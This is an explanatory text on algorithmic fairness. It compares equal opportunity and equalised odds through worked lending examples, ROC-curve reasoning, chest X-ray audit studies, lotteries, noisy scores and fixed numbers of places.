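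Equalised odds cost the lender 19.8 per cent of its maximum profit, because the groups' ROC curves differed. The score was most accurate for white people, and equal opportunity still let the lender benefit from that accuracy. Equalised odds required the lender's decisions to be as inaccurate for every group as they were for the group that was hardest to predict. It also made lending more cautious, so non-defaulters in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan. Equal opportunity left a gap in false positive rates, with defaulters from minority groups able to get loans more easily than white defaulters.

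The data behind these figures are more than twenty years old, and Fannie Mae has since dropped its minimum score of 620. The percentages also depend on how the study defined default. An 18 per cent chance of default on any account corresponded to a chance of only about 2 per cent on a new loan, so the imagined lender was much more cautious than its break-even point suggests. The two rules differ in cost because equalised odds wastes whatever accuracy the score has for the better-predicted groups, and this reason applies to other data too.

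Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, used the same data to work out how the lotteries would affect individual applicants. The Hispanic group had the lowest curve at the chosen point, so it kept a single fixed cutoff, while the other three groups faced lotteries. On a scale from 0 to 100, white applicants who scored 25 and 49.5 had the same 50 per cent chance of a loan, although those who scored 25 were 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant who scored 24.5 had no chance, despite being almost as creditworthy as one who scored 25. Small and colleagues propose making the chance of a loan rise smoothly with the score. In their tests this hardly changed accuracy or the match between the groups' error rates. It makes the lottery less arbitrary, but chance still decides many applications.

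### Whether more elaborate methods do better

Many researchers assumed that altering the training data or the way a model learns could improve on the simple correction of separate cutoffs. Cruz and Hardt tested that assumption on more than 11,000 models. Most predicted facts such as income, employment or health insurance from American census survey records, and the fairness requirement was equalised odds between racial groups.

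Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to the cutoff method in two ways. Researchers usually held it to exactly equal error rates while allowing rival methods some slack, and the rival methods often started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt gave all the methods the same slack. To find out how good each rival's underlying scores were, they also undid its fairness correction by choosing the group cutoffs that made its scores most accurate. They then took the most accurate model for each task and applied separate cutoffs to it, with lotteries where necessary. At every level of inequality in error rates, this adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of statistical error.

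In three of the five census tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate model. Cruz and Hardt infer that the method helped by giving a better score.

This agrees with a proof by Hardt and colleagues that if a score is close to the best possible prediction from the available data, the best decisions derived from it under equal opportunity or equalised odds are close to the best that any method could achieve from those data. Other researchers have constructed counterexamples for some loss functions, but Cruz and Hardt found no sign of them in their data. They did not test images or text, where scores may be further from the best possible.

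So there is good evidence that separate cutoffs make about the best use of a given score, at least for records of this kind, and that the lender needs a better score to do better.

### Displaced scores and uninformative scores

A group's cutoff determines its point on its own ROC curve, but only a more informative score can raise the curve. The effect that separate cutoffs can have therefore depends on why the TPRs differed under the common cutoff.

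One group's scores may be as informative as the other's but lower, for qualified and unqualified members alike. Both groups then have the same ROC curve, but a common cutoff puts them at different points on it. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching", and call them "identical" only if a common cutoff also puts both groups at the same point. If the curves match, a separate cutoff for each group can equalise both the TPRs and the FPRs without a lottery.

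The score may instead be less informative about one group, whose ROC curve is then lower. Separate cutoffs can still equalise the TPRs, but that group will have the higher FPR, because the lower curve has a higher FPR at the same TPR.

Groups H and L, which differ in average ability, come close to pure displacement because their curves are within about three percentage points of each other at any given FPR. The strong-score and weak-score groups differ only in how informative the score is. H and the strong-score group have the same distribution of scores and abilities, so they share the first row of the table. The other rows give the results for L and the weak-score group at the common cutoff of 1 and at the cutoff that raises each group's TPR to 29.2 per cent.

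| Group | Cutoff | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, or strong-score group | 1 | 29.2% | 2.5% | 92% |
| L | 1 | 8.6% | 0.3% | 90% |
| L | 0.33 | 29.2% | 2.8% | 77% |
| Weak-score group | 1 | 3.7% | 0.9% | 81% |
| Weak-score group | 0.40 | 29.2% | 12.8% | 69% |

Lowering L's cutoff nearly closes the gap in both error rates. Lowering the weak-score group's cutoff closes the TPR gap but opens an FPR gap of ten points, because the lender has to accept many unqualified members to find enough qualified ones. If the score were completely uninformative, the group's FPR would rise to the target TPR.

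The PPVs move apart in both cases. For L, this happens even though the error rates almost match, because only 24 per cent of L is qualified, compared with 50 per cent of H. A lender who cared most about PPV would need different rules. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, derive the best such rules for scores that take a limited number of values.

### Chest X-rays at a shared cutoff

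Medical imaging provides recent evidence on which kind of difference is common. A model gives each X-ray a score for a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and flags the image if the score reaches a cutoff. The TPR, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of images with the finding that the model flags, and the FPR is the share of images without the finding that it flags.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined one type of model on two large American collections of X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. For fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR, the model had a TPR of 84 per cent and an FPR of 22 per cent for white patients, against 79 and 15 per cent for black patients. A hospital would therefore conclude that the model worked better for white patients if it looked only at missed cases,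 and better for black patients if it looked only at false alarms. The AUCs were close, at 0.89 for white patients and 0.91 for black patients, so the model separated images with fluid from those without it about equally well in both groups.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this holds more widely. The researchers built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine publicly available image encoders, which are programs that turn an image into a list of numbers. They gave each model one cutoff for all patients, set to catch 80 per cent of cases in a separate set of images. They compared racial groups within each collection, which they treated as one hospital.

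| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant racial difference in FPR | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap between highest and lowest FPR | 12 points | 6 points |
| Models in which one racial group had both the lowest TPR and the lowest FPR | 60 of 117 | 48 of 117 |
| Number expected if the two rankings were unrelated | about 29 | 39 |

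Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median model gave false alarms less often for Hispanic patients than for white patients, but missed the finding more often. It flagged 13 per cent of images without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28 per cent for white patients. Of images with the finding, it flagged 50 per cent and 70 per cent respectively.

This pattern would appear if a group's scores were all somewhat lower. Fewer of its images would reach the shared cutoff, whether or not they contained the finding, so its true and false positive rates would both fall. Changing how the encoders learned made little difference. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained their own encoders, the median gap in false positive rates within hospitals was 9.6 points with racially balanced data and 8.9 points with the natural mix of patients. With an untrained encoder that had random settings, the gap was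 9.3 points.

However, the error rates alone would not be enough to show displacement, because an uninformative score can produce the same pattern. In the table of cutoffs above, the weak-score group also had the lower TPR and the lower FPR at the common cutoff of 1, because its scores bunch around the average. The case for displacement therefore depends on the finding that the AUCs did not differ significantly, and that finding has limits.

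A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. In MIMIC-CXR, the median gap in AUC between the best and worst racial groups was 0.060. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.046, and a gap typically had to reach about 0.082 to be significant, even before correcting for testing many models. To check how well the test could detect a real difference, Lotfinia and colleagues assigned race labels to patients at random and then added noise to the scores of the smallest group. When the noise was half as variable as the scores, the median AUC gap was 0.042, and the test detected a difference only a quarter of the time. The test could therefore have missed a score that was moderately less informative for one group.

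The evidence on TPRs is also weaker than the evidence on FPRs. Neither hospital showed a significant racial difference in TPR, so the claim that the two rates fall together depends on how often the same group had both the lowest TPR and the lowest FPR. In CheXpert, this happened in 48 of 117 models, when 39 were expected. That excess is small, and the models share the same patients, so they are not independent tests. Displacement is the best explanation of the MIMIC-CXR results and a plausible one for CheXpert. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether separate cutoffs would remove the gaps.

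By contrast, AUCs within hospitals differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models. For many findings, then, the models are worse in some age groups at distinguishing images with the finding from images without it. A separate cutoff for each age group could equalise TPRs within each of these models, but it would leave FPR gaps that only a better model could close.

### How an auditor can tell the two causes apart

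An auditor with scores, groups and outcomes can draw an ROC curve for each group and compare the curves over the range of cutoffs the organisation might use. Curves that coincide show that one group's scores are displaced relative to the other's. Separate cutoffs can then equalise both error rates, which they cannot do if one curve is lower. The AUC summarises each curve, but equal AUCs do not prove that the curves match, because curves that cross can have the same area beneath them.

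Sometimes the error rates at one cutoff are enough to rule out pure displacement. A ROC curve never slopes downwards, so if one group has both a lower TPR and a higher FPR than the other, the two cannot share a curve. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* reports an audit of a pneumonia detector that found roughly this combination. The model detected 200 of 250 pneumonia cases in women and 205 of 250 in men. Among equal numbers of women and men without pneumonia, it raised 73 false alarms for women and 55 for men. If exact, these figures would mean that the curves differ, but the gap in detected cases was small enough to be chance, so the groups may still share a curve.

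When both rates are lower for one group, some auditors check Youden's J, which is the TPR minus the FPR. Glocker and colleagues found that J was almost the same for black and white patients (0.64 and 0.63 for fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR) and interpreted this as the model performing differently for the two groups, but no worse for either. This check works best at cutoffs where J is near its maximum, because J changes little from one cutoff to the next there. At other cutoffs it can mislead. At a cutoff of 1, J is 0.27 for group H and 0.08 for group L, although their ROC curves are nearly the same.

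A more direct test for displacement compares people across groups. A group's ordinary AUC compares only members of that group with each other, so adding ten points to everyone in the group leaves it unchanged. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) propose a cross-group AUC, or xAUC, which is the chance that a qualified member of one group outscores an unqualified member of the other. Within groups, a model they trained on the COMPAS data had a slightly higher AUC for black defendants (0.74) than for white defendants (0.70). Across groups, a black defendant who did not reoffend had a better score than a white defendant who committed another violent crime in only 60 per cent of pairs. A white defendant who did not reoffend had a better score than a black defendant who committed another violent crime in 81 per cent.

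For the strong-score and weak-score groups, by contrast, the ordinary AUCs differ (0.83 and 0.66), but the two cross-group AUCs are equal because neither group's scores are higher overall. Real scores will often be both shifted and less informative for one group, so an auditor should calculate both kinds of AUC.

Measured differences between racial groups depend on how the data are pooled and counted, as well as on the choice of measure. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all their hospitals, racial differences in AUC were significant in 40 of the 117 models, although none had been significant within either hospital that recorded race. The racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. Counting images instead of patients can also create false differences, because several images of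 one person are not independent evidence. When race labels were assigned at random, testing by image produced an FPR gap about half the time, compared with about 5 per cent when testing by patient.

Even a careful audit of this kind cannot show why scores are displaced. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test images so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The displacement then disappeared for one CheXpert task, identifying X-rays with no disease, but some remained for another, detecting fluid around the lungs. The displacement in the first task probably came from which patients were in the data rather than from the model.

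Hardt and colleagues proved that it may be impossible to settle the question from scores, groups and outcomes alone. They describe two lenders. One adjusts each applicant's score using a stand-in for race, such as the language spoken at home, because the groups have different default rates. The other uses only wealth, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would call the first lender's practice racial profiling and the second's ordinary lending.

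Yet Hardt and colleagues construct a case in which the two lenders' data are statistically identical. In one group 88 per cent of people are qualified, and in the other 12 per cent. If both lenders accept everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, the first group has a TPR of 98 per cent and an FPR of 50 per cent, while the second has a TPR of 50 per cent and an FPR of 2 per cent. The two groups' ROC curves match exactly, so separate cutoffs can bring both groups to a TPR of 84 per cent and an FPR of 16 per cent, but only if the lender requires an 88 per cent chance of repayment from one group and a 12 per cent chance from the other. These figures are the same for both lenders, so an auditor would have to find out what went into the score to tell which lender was profiling.

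## When the score says nothing about one group

When the score is weaker for one group, equalising the true positive rates leaves that group with a higher false positive rate. The effect is greatest when the score is uninformative and the group's ROC curve is the diagonal. A lender can still give qualified members of both groups the same chance of a loan, but unqualified members of the group with the uninformative score then have that same chance.

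### Why the two rates are always equal

Suppose the score is statistically independent of repayment in group B. Then qualified and unqualified members of B have the same distribution of scores. If 10 per cent of qualified members score above 700, 10 per cent of unqualified members do too.

Any rule based on the score gives an applicant with score s some chance of acceptance, a(s). With a fixed cutoff, a(s) is 1 at or above the cutoff and 0 below it. With a lottery it can be anything in between. The TPR is the average of a(s) among qualified members, and the FPR is its average among unqualified members. Both averages run over the same distribution of scores, so

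TPR = E[a(S) | qualified] = E[a(S)] = E[a(S) | unqualified] = FPR

The middle term is the average over everyone in B, which is the acceptance rate. All three rates are therefore equal at every cutoff. If the lender accepts anyone in B, the PPV equals the base rate, because TPR = PPV × acceptance rate ÷ base rate.

The proof does not assume that scores follow a bell curve or are calibrated, and it also covers rules other than a single cutoff, such as accepting only people with middling scores. Conversely, if the TPR equals the FPR at every cutoff, the same share of qualified and unqualified people score above each one, so their score distributions are identical.

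If the score is also calibrated, everyone in B must have the same score. The share of people in B who are qualified equals B's base rate at every score, and a calibrated score has to equal that share.

### A thousand applicants from each group

Groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 500 would repay. The scores are calibrated in both groups.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
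|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| A | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| B | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The lender earns one unit on each loan that is repaid and loses 1.5 units on each default. It breaks even on an applicant with a 60 per cent chance of repaying, since 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5. Its most profitable common cutoff is therefore 0.6. At that cutoff it lends to the 500 high scorers in A, of whom 400 repay and 100 default, and gains 400 − 150 = 250 units. The TPR is 80 per cent in A and zero in B, although the two groups contain the same number of good borrowers.

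At a common cutoff of 0.4, nothing changes for A, but the lender accepts everyone in B, so the TPR is 80 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B.

Even a tiny difference in scores can have this effect. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) gives the example of a population in which every member of one group has a probability of 0.51 and everyone else has 0.49. A cutoff of 0.5 completely separates the first group from everyone else.

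### Why group B needs a lottery

To raise B's TPR to 80 per cent, the lender must accept 80 per cent of B. A separate fixed cutoff cannot do this, because everyone in B has the same score. Fixed cutoffs can give A a TPR of 0, 80 or 100 per cent, and B a TPR of 0 or 100 per cent. Without a lottery, the lender can therefore equalise the TPRs only by accepting everyone, which would lose 500 units, or by accepting no one. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) finds more generally that fixed cutoffs may leave only trivial solutions like these, whereas randomisation guarantees that a solution exists.

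The problem also arises under fairness requirements other than equal opportunity, such as equal acceptance rates. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) describes a population in which all the members of one group look alike, and 75 per cent of them are qualified. The other group divides into two halves, one with 50 per cent qualified and the other with none. The only fixed rules that give both groups the same acceptance rate are to accept everyone or to accept no one, and each is wrong about half the population. A lender could instead accept half of each group, using a lottery for the people who look alike and choosing the better half of the other group. It would then be wrong about 37.5 per cent of the population.

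If the lender gives everyone in B an 80 per cent chance of a loan, the TPRs match on average, but not in every draw. If the lender picks exactly 800 people from B at random, about 387 to 413 of them would repay in 95 per cent of draws, giving a TPR of about 77 to 83 per cent.

If B's scores were random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, instead of all being 0.5, a fixed cutoff of 0.2 would accept 80 per cent of the group without a separate draw. Applicants would be no better off, because acceptance would still be random.

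In this example the lender does not need to know anyone's group. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* suggests drawing a separate random cutoff for each applicant. With cutoffs spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the people at 0.51 and 0.49 would have acceptance chances of 55 and 45 per cent instead of 100 and zero. For groups A and B, the lender could give every applicant a cutoff of 0.4 with probability 80 per cent and 0.6 otherwise. Members of A score above both cutoffs or below both, so the draw would affect only B. If some members of A scored 0.5, the draw would affect them too.

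Randomising reduces bias between groups but adds variation between individuals, which *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* treats as a drawback. The paper notes that courts already tolerate some variation of this kind, since they assign defendants at random to harsher or more lenient judges.

People can also easily defeat a lottery if they can enter it more than once. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes a hypothetical bank customer who asks for the model to be run again until it approves the loan. A second attempt would raise the chance of a loan in B from 80 to 96 per cent. If everyone kept trying until approved, the lender would accept all of B and its gain would fall to zero. To prevent this, the lender would have to record each applicant's first draw and stick to it.

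Small and colleagues object that lotteries can give people in one group odds that nobody in another group gets. In their credit example, some black applicants have a 97.2 per cent chance of a loan, while no white applicant does. Here, everyone in B has an 80 per cent chance, while everyone in A has a chance of either 100 per cent or zero. Small and colleagues' smoother lottery does not help B, because everyone in B has the same score.

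### Which gaps close and which open

The lottery changes nothing for A. The table compares B's results under the common cutoff of 0.6 with its results under the lottery.

| | A, under either rule | B, common cutoff | B, lottery | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 80% | 0% | 80% | 80 points | None |
| FPR | 20% | 0% | 80% | 20 points | 60 points |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 0% | 80% | 50 points | 30 points |
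| PPV | 80% | No one accepted | 50% | Undefined | 30 points |

The TPR gap disappears. The gap in acceptance rates shrinks and changes direction, so B's rate is now higher than A's. The FPR gap also changes direction and triples in size. A member of B who would default is now four times as likely to get a loan as a member of A who would. Members of A repay 80 per cent of their loans, compared with 50 per cent for members of B.

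Of the 800 people in B who get loans, 400 repay and are better off than under the common cutoff, while the other 400 default. The lottery excludes another 200, of whom 100 would have repaid. Defaults across both groups rise from 100 to 500, and four-fifths of them are in B, so if default seriously harms borrowers, the gap in harm between the groups also grows. One of the main disputes between supporters of common and separate cutoffs is whether that harm should count against the rule.

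The ratio of successes to failures among B's borrowers depends on B's base rate, not on the target TPR. If 90 per cent of B were qualified, nine out of ten borrowers chosen by the lottery would repay. At a base rate of 50 per cent, lowering the target would reduce the number of defaults, but half of B's borrowers would still default.

The starting point also affects which gaps seem to shrink. Suppose a default cost only two-thirds of what a repaid loan earned, so that the lender started with a common cutoff of 0.4 and accepted everyone in B. The cheapest way to equalise the TPRs would again be to accept 80 per cent of B, which gives the lottery column in the table. But compared with the lenient cutoff, the FPR gap would fall from 80 to 60 points and the acceptance gap from 50 to 30, while the PPVs would stay the same. The lender would have reduced three disparities by refusing 200 members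 of B, half of whom would have repaid, without giving anyone in either group a new loan.

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also found that adjusting a model's outputs can redistribute disparities between groups without consistently reducing them. It tested six adjustment methods on an early warning system built from 168,550 student records at a college in Ontario. Two of the methods favoured groups that were already ahead, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

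In that system the good outcome is finishing a programme, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. If groups A and B were students, the lottery would produce 400 false positives in B. A college that monitored only the TPR would see 80 per cent for both groups and conclude that the problem was solved. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the monitored measures converge while the errors that people experience persist or get worse. Their evidence comes from a single college and from simulated limits on access to the model, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't measure how common it is.

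### What the lottery costs the lender

The lender earns 400 units and loses 600 on the 800 loans to B, so its total gain falls from 250 units to 50. This is still the largest gain available under equal opportunity, because for each percentage point of TPR up to 80, the lender gains 3.125 units from A and loses 2.5 from B. Above a TPR of 80 per cent, it would also have to lend to A's low scorers, most of whom would default.

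If a default cost more than 1.6 times what a repaid loan earned, the lender would lose more on B than it gained on A at every target, and would do best to stop lending. Without the requirement to equalise TPRs, lending to A's high scorers would stay profitable until a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned. Between those two ratios, the requirement would deprive 400 good borrowers in A of their loans without helping anyone in B.

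Reich found a limit of the same kind when simulating loans to American households. Separate cutoffs that equalised true positive rates between education groups eliminated all profit once a default cost about 45 times as much as a good loan earned. That limit is much higher partly because about nine in ten people in both groups met their payments.

These calculations assume that the lender can make any number of loans. If the number is fixed, each loan to B means one fewer for A. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that equal opportunity can then result in nearly all the places going to a group the decision-maker knows almost nothing about.

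### Equalised odds makes the good score useless too

Equalised odds requires the FPRs to match as well as the TPRs. B's TPR and FPR are equal under any rule, so A's must also be equal. Suppose the lender accepts a share h of A's high scorers and a share l of its low scorers. Then

TPR of A = 0.8h + 0.2l

FPR of A = 0.2h + 0.8l

These are equal only if h = l, so the lender has to give a person with an 80 per cent chance of repaying the same chance of a loan as a person with a 20 per cent chance.

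If A's score took more than two values, the lender could still use it in unusual ways, such as accepting some of the highest-scoring and some of the lowest-scoring applicants and refusing those in the middle. But the TPR would still have to equal the FPR, so the people it accepted would be no more likely to repay than those it refused.

A loan made by lottery loses a quarter of a unit on average in either group. Accepting 80 per cent of both groups would lose 400 units, so the lender does best by lending to no one. The good borrowers in A then lose their loans, and those in B are no better off than under the common cutoff.

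The credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied showed a milder form of this loss. If the lender cannot predict outcomes at all in one group, it cannot use its information about any group. Even if each rate could differ by five percentage points between the groups, A's TPR could exceed its FPR by at most ten points, whereas the score would allow a difference of sixty without the constraint.

### Giving group B a slightly informative score

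A lottery gives more loans to B's good borrowers, but it does not help the lender find them. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) reaches the same conclusion about universities. Different admission thresholds increase diversity, but a school still identifies the most able members less accurately in a group whose skills it measures poorly than in other groups.

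Suppose the lender learns a little about B, so that half the group now scores 0.6 and half scores 0.4. Of the 500 higher scorers, 300 would repay, as would 200 of the 500 lower scorers. To reach a TPR of 80 per cent, the lender accepts all the higher scorers and half the lower scorers, chosen by lot. That half adds 100 people who repay and 150 who default. B's FPR is now 350 out of 500, or 70 per cent, down from 80 per cent. The table continues the example, with the target still at 80 per cent, until B's score is as good as A's.

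| B's scores | AUC in B | B's acceptance rate | B's FPR | B's PPV | Lender's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.6 | 75% | 70% | 53% | 125 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.7 | 67% | 53% | 60% | 250 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 500 |

The side effects shrink slowly at first as the score improves. The first improvement reduces B's FPR by 10 percentage points, the second by 17 and the third by 33. A score that is only slightly better than useless therefore leaves most of the FPR gap at this target.

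If the lender could choose the target, it would lower it from 80 to 60 per cent, the most profitable level when half of B scores 0.6. It would accept all of B's higher scorers and none of its lower scorers, so B would no longer face a lottery. In A, it would accept only three-quarters of the high scorers, chosen by lottery, and 100 good borrowers would lose their loans. The next table gives the lender's highest possible gain under each rule.

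| B's scores | Common cutoff of 0.6 | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 250 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 250 | 188 | 0 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 375 | 344 | 250 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

With a common cutoff, the first improvement in B's score is worth nothing to the lender, because the lender only breaks even on people who score 0.6. Under equal opportunity, the same improvement is worth 138 units. This fits Hardt and colleagues' argument that equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor prediction from the applicants to the lender, who can pay for better data.

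They expected equalised odds to give a much stronger incentive of the same kind. Over the whole range, the incentive here is stronger, since making B's score as informative as A's is worth 500 units under equalised odds and 450 under equal opportunity. But the first improvement is worth nothing under equalised odds, so a lender that could afford only a small improvement would have no reason to make it.

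### Noise lowers the value of the people selected

The pattern in these tables can also arise when scores take more than two values. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, study a decision-maker who sees each person's true value plus an error and accepts people whose assessed value is high enough. Two groups have the same distribution of true values and the same kind of error, but one group's errors are larger. If the decision-maker accepts the same share of each group, the average true value of those accepted is no higher in the noisier group than in the other, and it is strictly lower if values and errors follow bell curves.

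The proof relies on the fact that larger errors make acceptance depend less on true value, so people below some crossing point become more likely to get in and people above it less likely. Since the total number accepted is fixed, the places gained below the crossing point equal those lost above it. The same argument shows that the share of accepted people who meet any given standard cannot be higher in the noisier group. When the standard is being qualified, this share is the group's PPV.

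The strong-score and weak-score groups from earlier sections both have an average ability of zero, and the score captures half the variance in ability in the first group and one-eighth in the second. If the lender accepts the top 16 per cent of each, the average ability of those accepted is 1.53 in the strong-score group and 0.76 in the weak-score group. As the noise grows without limit, the average among those accepted falls towards zero, the average of everyone in the group. Similarly, if the lender accepts half of A and half of B in the loan example, it gains half a unit on each loan to A and loses a quarter of a unit on each loan to B.

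The result requires equal acceptance rates. If both groups instead face the same fixed cutoff on their noisy assessments, the people accepted from the noisier group can be worth more on average. Lu and Smits show that, when true values and errors follow bell curves and are unrelated, this can happen only if the cutoff would accept more than about 80 per cent of people without noise. For example, a cutoff might accept 95 per cent of a group when there are no errors. Adding errors as variable as the true values lowers the acceptance rate to 88 per cent and raises the average value of those accepted from 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations above the group's mean. The decisions are still worse overall, because the noise excludes many people worth accepting.

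Equal opportunity fixes the TPR rather than the acceptance rate, but the noisier group still has a lower PPV when the groups have the same distribution of true values. If the lender accepted both groups at the rate at which the less noisy group reaches the target TPR, the noisier group would have a lower PPV and therefore a lower TPR. The lender therefore has to accept a larger share of the noisier group to reach the target. It then accepts the same number of qualified people per head from each group, but more people per head overall from the noisier group. The extra people are all unqualified, so the noisier group has a higher FPR and a lower PPV.

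## When the number of places is fixed

In the previous example, the lender could approve 800 members of group B without refusing anyone in A. Many institutions have a fixed number of places, so accepting one person means refusing another. Bachmat and Livni Navon list specialist appointments, hospital beds, research grants and programmes for gifted children as examples. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) add scholarships and jobs, and note that even a bank can lend only a limited amount in a given period.

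### What the limit decides

Suppose the lender has money for exactly 500 loans. Groups A and B still have 1,000 applicants each, and half of each group would repay. If the lender accepts T qualified people, it also accepts 500 − T unqualified people and refuses 1,000 − T qualified ones. Each extra qualified person it accepts means one fewer mistake of each kind. The relative cost of the two mistakes determined the best target in the earlier examples, but it no longer matters here. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove this for any fixed number of places, provided the decision-maker fills them all, so they judge a rule by how many qualified people it accepts.

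The limit often decides the cutoff as well. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) describe a rule that first finds the common cutoff that best balances missed cases, false alarms and the gap in TPRs. If that cutoff would accept more people than there are places, the rule raises it until everyone accepted has a place. In more than 80 per cent of the configurations they tested, the number of places set the final cutoff, and the balance among the three quantities had no effect. They chose the configurations themselves, so the figure does not show how often this happens in practice.

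When there are few places, the cutoff is high, which works against the group that is harder to predict. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* for two groups with the same bell curve of true quality. If the applicants with the highest predictions are selected, the harder-to-predict group has the lower acceptance rate whenever there are places for fewer than half of the applicants.

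If the strong-score and weak-score groups from earlier sections are the same size and places go to the applicants with the highest predicted abilities, the strong-score group's share grows quickly as places become scarcer. It gets half of the places when there are enough for half of all applicants, 64 per cent when there are enough for a quarter, and 96 per cent when there are enough for one in twenty. Cornell and Welch (1996) described the extreme case, in which an employer hires only the best prospect from a large pool. If employers judge people of their own background more accurately, the top applicant is likely to share that background, even when the groups do not differ and the employer has no preference between them.

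### Tail dominance

Bachmat and Livni Navon describe an information gap by looking only at high scores, because only people with high scores compete for the places. Group A has "tail dominance" over group B above a score t₀ if, for every score r from t₀ upwards,

share of A scoring above r ≥ share of B scoring above r

In the loan example, half of A scores 0.8 and the other half 0.2, while everyone in B scores 0.5. For any r from 0.5 up to 0.8, half of A scores above r and nobody in B does. The condition fails at lower scores. For example, all of B scores above 0.4, but only half of A does. So A has tail dominance above a t₀ of 0.5.

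A group could also dominate the tail because more of its members are qualified, but equal base rates rule this out. The average of a calibrated score is the group's base rate, so two groups with the same base rate have the same average score. If one group has more high scores, it must also have more low scores, so its scores are more spread out.

In one of Bachmat and Livni Navon's simulations, the two groups' scores had the same average, but one group's scores had twice the variance. When there were places for 1 per cent of people, the more variable group got over 80 per cent of the places. The simulation slightly exaggerates the effect of spread because it replaced negative scores with zero, which raised the more variable group's average.

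*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* finds that a university with limited places can increase disparities by dropping a test, because it then knows less about each applicant, especially those from non-traditional backgrounds. Whether this loss of information outweighs the benefit to people who had no access to the test depends on what else is in the application.

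### Why equal opportunity favours the group that is harder to predict

Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, with tail dominance and equal base rates, equal opportunity accepts at least as large a share of B as of A. If the groups are the same size, B gets at least half of the places. The theorem also requires that

- the scores are calibrated in both groups;
- each group has enough people scoring t₀ or more to fill all the places by itself;
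- extra places would always bring in more qualified members of either group.

The loan example only just has enough high scorers, since exactly 500 members of A score 0.5 or more.

The theorem follows from ranking each group by score and comparing people of the same rank. Tail dominance means that the tenth-best member of A scores at least as high as the tenth-best member of B, and so on down to t₀. If both groups had the same number of places, A's would therefore go to at least as many qualified people as B's. But equal opportunity with equal base rates requires selecting the same number of qualified people from each group, so B needs at least as many places as A.

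In the loan example, 80 per cent of high scorers in A are qualified, compared with 50 per cent of applicants in B. If A gets a places and B gets b, equal TPRs require 0.8a = 0.5b. Since a + b = 500, A gets about 192 places and B about 308. Each group then has about 154 of its 500 qualified people accepted, a TPR of 31 per cent.

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Qualified people accepted | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B |
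|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 500 | 0 | 400 | 80% and 0% | 20% and 0% |
| Equal opportunity | 192 | 308 | 308 | 31% and 31% | 8% and 31% |
| Proportional fairness | 250 | 250 | 325 | 40% and 25% | 10% and 25% |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 250 | 250 | 325 | 40% and 25% | 10% and 25% |

(The next two sub-sections explain the last two rules.)

When loans were unlimited, matching the TPRs took no loans from A. With a fixed number, 246 qualified members of A lose their loans and 154 qualified members of B gain them. The FPR gap reverses and grows slightly, from 20 points to 23. Equalised odds would be worse still, because it would again force the lender to ignore A's scores. The places would then be filled by lottery among all 2,000 applicants, and only 250 qualified people would get loans.

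In this example, equal acceptance rates would give each group 250 places and accept 325 qualified people, 17 more than equal opportunity accepts. The ranking was the opposite in the credit data that Hardt and colleagues studied, where equal acceptance rates cost the lender about four times as much as equal opportunity did.

There is still a good argument for equal opportunity when places are fixed. It makes the lower of the two TPRs as high as possible, a goal known as max-min fairness. If one group's TPR is higher, moving a few places to the other group raises the lower rate, so the lower rate is highest when the two are equal. Goethals and colleagues prove that the same holds for any harm that shrinks as a group gets more places. In the loan example, no way of sharing 500 places gives qualified people in both groups more than a 31 per cent chance of a place.

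Bachmat and Livni Navon define max-min fairness slightly differently, using the number of qualified people accepted per member of each group. The two versions agree when base rates are equal, but otherwise equal opportunity gives more places to the group with the higher base rate than their version does.

### How large the loss can become

Equal opportunity reduced the number of qualified people accepted by 23 per cent in the loan example. The loss can be far larger when qualified people are rare.

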